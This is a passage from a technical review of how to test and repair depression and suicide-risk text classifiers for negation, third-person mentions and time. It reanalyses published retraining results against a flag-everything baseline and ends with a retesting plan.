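Xu and Hu (2026) ran a cleaner invariance test in *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*. They had GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B sort social media posts into four levels of depression severity, both in English and in Chinese translation. They ran each model 30 times on each version at temperature 0 and used the most common answer.

GPT-4o was about equally accurate in English (44.6%) and Chinese (43.3%), but the direction of its errors differed. It underestimated severity only in Chinese for 43 posts and only in English for 11. For Qwen3, the figures were 46 and 17. A service that checked only accuracy would probably miss that its Chinese-speaking users were getting lower severity ratings.

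Both the instructions and the posts changed language, so either could be responsible. Translation may also have softened some posts, although a second translation method gave broadly similar results. Xu and Hu tested only language and none of the three edits, but their method of counting posts that the model misclassifies in one version but not the other would suit all three. A majority vote, however, treats 16 matching answers out of 30 the same as 30 out of 30, so testers should also report how close the votes were.

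### Written criteria for symptoms and for time

If an unclear target causes wrong answers, a more explicit prompt might help. In *Learning Evidence of Depression Symptoms via Prompt Induction*, Bao, Perez and colleagues (2026) used Gemma 3 27B to write a short guideline for each of the 21 BDI-II symptoms from labelled example sentences. Each guideline covers what counts as evidence, what doesn't, and how to treat borderline cases. Eight smaller models then used the guidelines to classify Reddit sentences.

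The guidelines gave the best overall F1 for six of the eight models. Gemma 3 4B gained the most over a prompt with only the symptom's definition, rising from 0.267 to 0.389. All eight models scored lower with the labelled examples directly in the prompt than with no examples. Even 0.389 is low, and results varied widely by symptom. Gemma 3 4B reached 0.714 for crying but 0 for loss of energy, which its guideline described in much the same words as tiredness.

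Bao and colleagues didn't edit any sentences, so their study doesn't test reversal, positive sentences or pronouns. Their task does require evidence about the writer, and the sentences that should get a "no" include past and hypothetical mentions. The expected result of a reversal also differs from that in the eRisk task, though both tasks use the word "relevance". Bao and colleagues' guidelines require signs that a symptom is *present*, so "I have plenty of energy" should presumably get a "no" for loss of energy, whereas it gets a "yes" under the eRisk definition.

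A guideline can also specify which time period to consider. In *Identifying Effective Strategies in Prompt Evolution for Stress and Emotion Prediction*, Yi, Yi and colleagues (2026) had a language model repeatedly revise its instructions for detecting stress in Reddit passages, and kept the revisions that scored well. In one search with Qwen3-8B, a revision added the rule that stress depends on the writer's current emotional state and not on past events. Macro-F1 on 100 development passages rose from 66.6% to 79.8%.

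The rule may not have caused the improvement, because the same revision added other criteria and examples. The starting prompt was only two sentences long, and all 19 of its direct revisions with a recorded score improved on it, by between 1.6 and 14.3 points. The development scores also didn't reliably predict performance on new data. Of the three prompts that the searches selected, the one that scored highest on the development passages (85.0%) scored lowest on the test passages (76.0%).

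Yi and colleagues studied stress rather than depression, and they didn't run the negation, positive-sentence or pronoun tests. A tester could check whether a model follows the time rule by changing "I feel trapped" to "I felt trapped last year, but I don't now" and comparing the ratings. This would isolate the rule's effect much better than a change in overall F1.

### Denials and third-person reports on current models

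None of these studies directly tests whether a prompted model lowers its depression or suicide-risk rating after an explicit denial, or when the symptoms are someone else's. A limited search of preprints found no study that does this on current models, though medical journals may contain one.

Current models may well handle "I don't feel hopeless" almost perfectly, and the gap is not evidence that they fail. Models had trouble with negation in FLUKE and in the ethical dilemmas, but those tests didn't involve screening, and newer models have replaced many of the ones tested.

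A new test should therefore include harder cases, or every model may pass. Good candidates are "I'm not just sad, I'm exhausted", the carer's post about her husband, and a denial of suicidal thoughts followed by a goodbye. Clinicians should agree on the expected rating for the last case before anyone runs the model.

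## Repairing a model that fails

The obvious repair is to add the sentences the model got wrong to its training data and retrain it. Novikova and Shkaruta did this with DECK, and F1 on unfamiliar data rose by as much as 53.93 points. But much of that rise could have come from the models simply flagging more texts as depressed. Sometimes the problem also lies outside the model, and retraining is the wrong repair.

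### Checking the test and the labels first

The test is the easiest thing to fix. Before changing a model, the developer should have people reread a sample of failed pairs, mixed with passed ones so that the readers don't know which are which. If one ambiguous sentence, such as "My family is happy I am alive", causes most of the failures, the developer should remove it from the test for every model, including those that passed.

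The labels may also be the problem. A classifier that learned from ScAN's merged class of ruled-out and unclear suicide attempts isn't trained to distinguish the two, and adding more denials to that class won't help. The developer has to split the class and find more examples of ruled-out attempts.

*Candidate Generation and Definition-Guided Verification for Sentence-Level Depression Symptom Recognition* (2026) uses labels that suit these tests better. Each label marks a named symptom as "present" or "absent" in a sentence, and the model can use the rest of the post to resolve negation, time and unclear references. Using these labels changes the model's target, because they describe a sentence and not a diagnosis.

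If the test and labels are sound, the model may lack either the ability or just the right examples. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, suggest training it briefly on a few examples of the kind it fails, then testing it on new examples and on the original test data:

- If it now does well on both, the original training data probably lacked variety.
- If neither result changes, the model itself probably can't handle the problem.
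- If it gets worse on the original data, the new examples conflict with the old ones, perhaps because one label is much more common among them.

In one experiment, training on 100 examples closed over 90% of a model's performance gap on a negation test. The test added the phrase "and false is not true" to every sentence, so the model only had to learn to ignore that phrase. The result doesn't show that so few examples would repair a model's handling of negation in general.

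### DECK's retraining experiment

For each model, Novikova and Shkaruta added the sentences from the directional tests with below-average pass rates to the existing training and development texts, making the texts longer without changing their number. They then retrained the model and tested it on datasets it had not trained on (out-of-distribution data). F1 rose in all 14 comparisons, and 12 of the rises were statistically significant.

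F1 does not count texts that are correctly left unflagged. A classifier that flags every text as depressed has a recall of 1 and a precision of *p*, the share of texts that are depressed. Its F1 is therefore 2*p*/(1 + *p*), or 66.7% on a balanced set. This classifier would score 68.96% on the self-diagnosis tweets (*p* = 1,303/2,476) and 45.89% on the interviews (*p* = 1,994/6,697). The published pass rates imply that 29 of the 57 health tweets are depressed, so it would score 67.44% on those.

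| Tested on | Trained on | Model | F1 before | F1 after | F1 if every text is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-diagnosis tweets | Health tweets | ALBERT | 52.63% | 68.09% | 68.96% |
| | Health tweets | BERT | 18.82% | 51.83% | 68.96% |
| | Health tweets | RoBERTa | 44.54% | 68.96% | 68.96% |
| | Interviews | RoBERTa | 11.80% | 65.73% | 68.96% |
| Interviews | Health tweets | ALBERT | 33.81% | 41.53% | 45.89% |
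| | Health tweets | BERT | 14.21% | 41.13% | 45.89% |
| | Health tweets | RoBERTa | 24.04% | 45.89% | 45.89% |
| | Self-diagnosis tweets | ALBERT | 36.61% | 42.66% | 45.89% |
| | Self-diagnosis tweets | BERT | 39.29% | 41.35% | 45.89% |
| | Self-diagnosis tweets | RoBERTa | 37.50% | 38.79% | 45.89% |
| Health tweets | Interviews | RoBERTa | 65.06% | 73.68% | 67.44% |
| | Self-diagnosis tweets | ALBERT | 69.05% | 70.18% | 67.44% |
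| | Self-diagnosis tweets | BERT | 70.89% | 72.73% | 67.44% |
| | Self-diagnosis tweets | RoBERTa | 70.73% | 80.00% | 67.44% |

None of the retrained models' ten scores on the self-diagnosis tweets and the interviews is higher than the score of a classifier that flags everything. RoBERTa trained on health tweets matches that classifier's score to two decimal places on both datasets, so it almost certainly flagged all or nearly all of the texts.

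The record F1 gain of 53.93 points, from 11.80% to 65.73%, could also have happened without the model understanding depression any better. If a share *p* of the texts are positive, a classifier that flags a random share *q* has an expected F1 of 2*pq*/(*p* + *q*). Flagging 6.6% of the self-diagnosis tweets at random would give 11.80%, and flagging 87.5% would give 65.73%. This doesn't prove that the retrained model was guessing, because a model can score lower than it would by flagging every text and still distinguish the classes better than chance.

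The starting scores are also in some doubt. For models trained on health tweets and tested on interviews, the paper's table of original results disagrees with its table of retraining results. BERT starts at 36.56% in the original table and 14.21% in the retraining table, so its gain is either 4.6 or 26.9 points. ALBERT's starting score also drops between the two tables, from 37.51% to 33.81%, while RoBERTa's rises from 13.07% to 24.04%.

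The health tweets are more encouraging. With only 57 texts, very few combinations of whole numbers produce each published F1, so we can work out roughly what the models did:

| Model and training data | Flagged before | Correct labels before | Flagged after | Correct labels after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, interviews | 54 | 28 | 28 or 47 | 42 or 37 |
| ALBERT, self-diagnosis tweets | 55 | 31 | 28 | 40 |
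| BERT, self-diagnosis tweets | 50 | 34 | 26, 37 or 48 | 42, 39 or 36 |
| RoBERTa, self-diagnosis tweets | 53 | 33 | 21 to 41 | 43 to 47 |

Here every retrained model flagged fewer tweets and labelled more tweets correctly. ALBERT's F1 rose by only about one point, even though its correct labels rose from 31 to 40. The set is tiny, but the models seem to have improved on these tweets.

For the other two datasets, we would need the share of depressed texts and the share of non-depressed texts that each model flagged, before and after retraining. If both shares rose, the model mostly predicted depression more often. An AUC from the scores would also help, because it doesn't depend on the cut-off. Novikova and Shkaruta report only F1 for the retrained models, so we also don't know whether those models passed more of the DECK tests or stayed accurate on their original data.

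### Training on edited pairs

A more careful approach is to train on *counterfactual* pairs, in which a small edit changes the correct label. If "I feel hopeless" is labeled "present" and "I don't feel hopeless" is labeled "absent", the model can't predict both labels correctly from the word "hopeless" alone.

This works when people can label the edited text. If the target is a diagnosis, nobody knows the label, but the developer can still train on the expected direction. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, turned CheckList's directional tests into a training penalty. When the score should not rise, the penalty is:

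−ln(1 − *e*), where *e* = max(0, *f*(*x′*) − *f*(*x*))

A rise from 0.70 to 0.80 incurs a penalty of 0.105, and no change incurs none, so a model can avoid the penalty by giving every text the same score. Something close to this happened to a sentiment model after further training on only invariance and directional tests. It labelled 95% of ordinary film reviews negative, although only 47% were. A developer can prevent this by also penalising the model unless the assertion's odds exceed the denial's by a set factor, such as the 1.5 in the corrected DECK rule.

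Mixing ordinary training data with the test cases is just as important. When Luz de Araujo and Roth trained a reading-comprehension model further on test cases alone, its share of exactly correct answers on ordinary questions fell from 84.6% to 3.8%. When they included ordinary data, the share was 83.4%.

Recent results from outside mental health suggest that edited pairs can help if they are good enough. In *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), checked counterfactuals raised performance on edited pairs from 62.8% to 74.6% and ordinary accuracy from 87.2% to 88.4%. Edits based on a word list raised performance on edited pairs to only 64.1% and slightly lowered ordinary accuracy. In *Macro* (2026), one weaker source of generated texts also reduced accuracy on both of the paper's tasks. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026), counterfactual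 training generally made models more robust on one task but less robust on the English part of another.

*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reports large gains on negation benchmarks after training on varied synthetic examples of negation and hedging. Switching to a newer general model without such training may not be enough. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) negated questions that models had answered correctly, and the models changed their answers in only 28.9% to 62.6% of cases.

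Work on mental-health models is further from what a tester needs. *ProMind-LLM* (2025) trains a language model on invented cases in which people's own accounts of their mental state are misleading, which is closer to concealment than to any of the three edits. *SynSym* (2026) generates synthetic descriptions of psychiatric symptoms. When it tested models trained only on these descriptions against one set of real tweets, it first used a language model to rewrite the tweets in clearer, more clinical language. A model that handles synthetic denials may likewise fail on denials as people actually write them. A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that trained a mental-health classifier on all three edits and then retested it on unseen ones.

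### Detecting negation and experiencer first

A developer can add a step that makes these distinctions explicit rather than rely on the classifier to learn them. *EDA* (2026) has a language model extract evidence for each PHQ-9 item from an interview before scoring begins. The model must preserve who has the symptom, when, and whether the statement is negated. It records denials separately and is instructed that "Absence of mention is not denial." Manduru and Domeniconi similarly tell their model to exclude advice to others, hypothetical statements and quotations.

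How the next step should use this information depends on the target. If the system deletes every denied symptom, "I don't feel hopeless" scores as if the writer had said nothing. That is fine for a model that detects only which symptoms the writer asserts, but it discards some evidence about the writer's present state and would ruin a relevance classifier, which has to recognize the topic even when the symptom is denied. Marking a symptom as denied or as someone else's is safer than deleting it.

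Errors in the first step also carry over to the second. If the detector wrongly marks a symptom as denied, even a perfect classifier can't recover it, so the developer should test the detector separately.

### Building the model around symptoms

A stricter option is to base the model's score only on symptoms. Nguyen, Yates and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires*, trained nine small classifiers, one for each PHQ-9 item. A final classifier judged whether a Reddit user was depressed from the outputs of these nine alone. They compared this design with a classifier that used BERT's full representation of the posts.

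The three datasets come from Reddit. In RSDD and eRisk 2018, users are labeled depressed if they reported a diagnosis, while TRT compares members of a depression forum with users of a general question forum. The table gives results for the symptom model that used the nine classifiers' internal representations. The last column assumes that each test set has the same share of depressed users as its full dataset.

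| Trained on → tested on | AUC, BERT | AUC, symptoms | F1, BERT | F1, symptoms | F1 if every user is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRT → eRisk | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| TRT → RSDD | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| RSDD → eRisk | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| RSDD → TRT | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| eRisk → RSDD | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| eRisk → TRT | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.19 |

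All six symptom-model scores are above the flag-everyone line, unlike most of DECK's retrained scores. But the symptom model's advantage over BERT is often smaller in AUC than in F1. In the first row, BERT ranked users nearly as well as the symptom model, but it scored too few depressed users above the fixed cut-off of 0.5. A better cut-off might have closed much of the F1 gap. BERT also did better than the symptom model whenever the training and test users came from the same dataset, for example with an F1 of 0.82 against 0.77 on TRT.

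Nguyen and colleagues used two of the three edits to make negative examples for training the symptom classifiers, changing "I" to "she" and phrases such as "tired" to "never tired". Leaving out the pronoun examples lowered the average F1 for symptom detection by about 0.06, and leaving out the negated ones lowered it by only about 0.01. The test posts were real posts chosen by keyword, so these drops don't measure how well the classifiers handle a deliberate reversal.

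Their treatment of positive language is more worrying. If a post mentioned a symptom but sounded happy, they removed it from the positive examples, and they used neutral and cheerful tweets as negative examples. That probably removed many false matches, but it could also teach a classifier to discount a month of poor sleep because the post also mentions a lovely lunch.

Symptom-based designs can also miss severe cases. Chen (2026), in *Structure vs. Chain-of-Thought*, had language models mark the PHQ-9 symptoms in each post and called a post severe if it had at least five. On posts mostly from mental-health forums, the two strongest models missed 42 of 50 severe posts this way. When they reasoned about the post and chose the label themselves, they missed 16 and 19. People rarely list five symptoms in one post, so a threshold designed for a full questionnaire is too high. However, the symptom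 lists were much more consistent between runs, and a clinician can check them item by item.

### Retesting with unseen edits

A model trained on "I don't feel hopeless" may pass on "I don't feel tired" because it has learned the phrase "I don't feel". To measure this problem, Luz de Araujo and Roth trained BERT models on ordinary data and CheckList cases, but left some kinds of test out of the training. The scores below combine the pass rate with performance on ordinary data, and 100 is perfect.

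| Task | No training on tests | New cases of trained tests | Tests left out of training | Whole categories left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 72.9 | 93.9 | 90.0 | 80.4 |
| Matching questions | 74.7 | 94.3 | 79.2 | 75.9 |
| Reading comprehension | 67.6 | 89.8 | 68.2 | 63.5 |

After training on a set of tests, every model scores much better on new cases of the same tests. For reading comprehension, almost none of that gain carries over to new kinds of test, and Luz de Araujo and Roth advised against training on such tests with the methods of the time. A retest therefore needs new forms of negation as well as new symptoms and sentences.

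A short plan for a depression classifier could look like this:

1. Before retraining, set aside whole types of edit. For example, train on "not" and "don't", and hold back "no longer", "never" and denials without a negation word, such as "my mood has been fine". For changes of person, train on sisters and friends, and hold back quoted speech and named people. Someone who hasn't seen the training edits should write the held-back ones.
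2. Keep all versions of a post, and all posts by the same writer, on the same side of the split. *Leakage-aware calibrated decision-level fusion for mental-health text classification* (2026) confines its added texts to a training set that shares no source material with the test set.
3. Retrain a second model with neutral sentences in place of the symptom sentences, and train both from several random starting points. Otherwise, longer texts or luck could explain the improvement.
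4. On ordinary texts, report AUC, the share of each class that the model flags, and the F1 of flagging everything.
5. Report separate pass rates for the original edits, new wordings of them, and the held-back types.
6. Check for overcorrection with sentences such as "I can't sleep" and "I'm not just sad, I'm exhausted", which should still score high.
7. Use the held-back edits only once. If the model fails and the developer trains on them, the next retest needs a new set.
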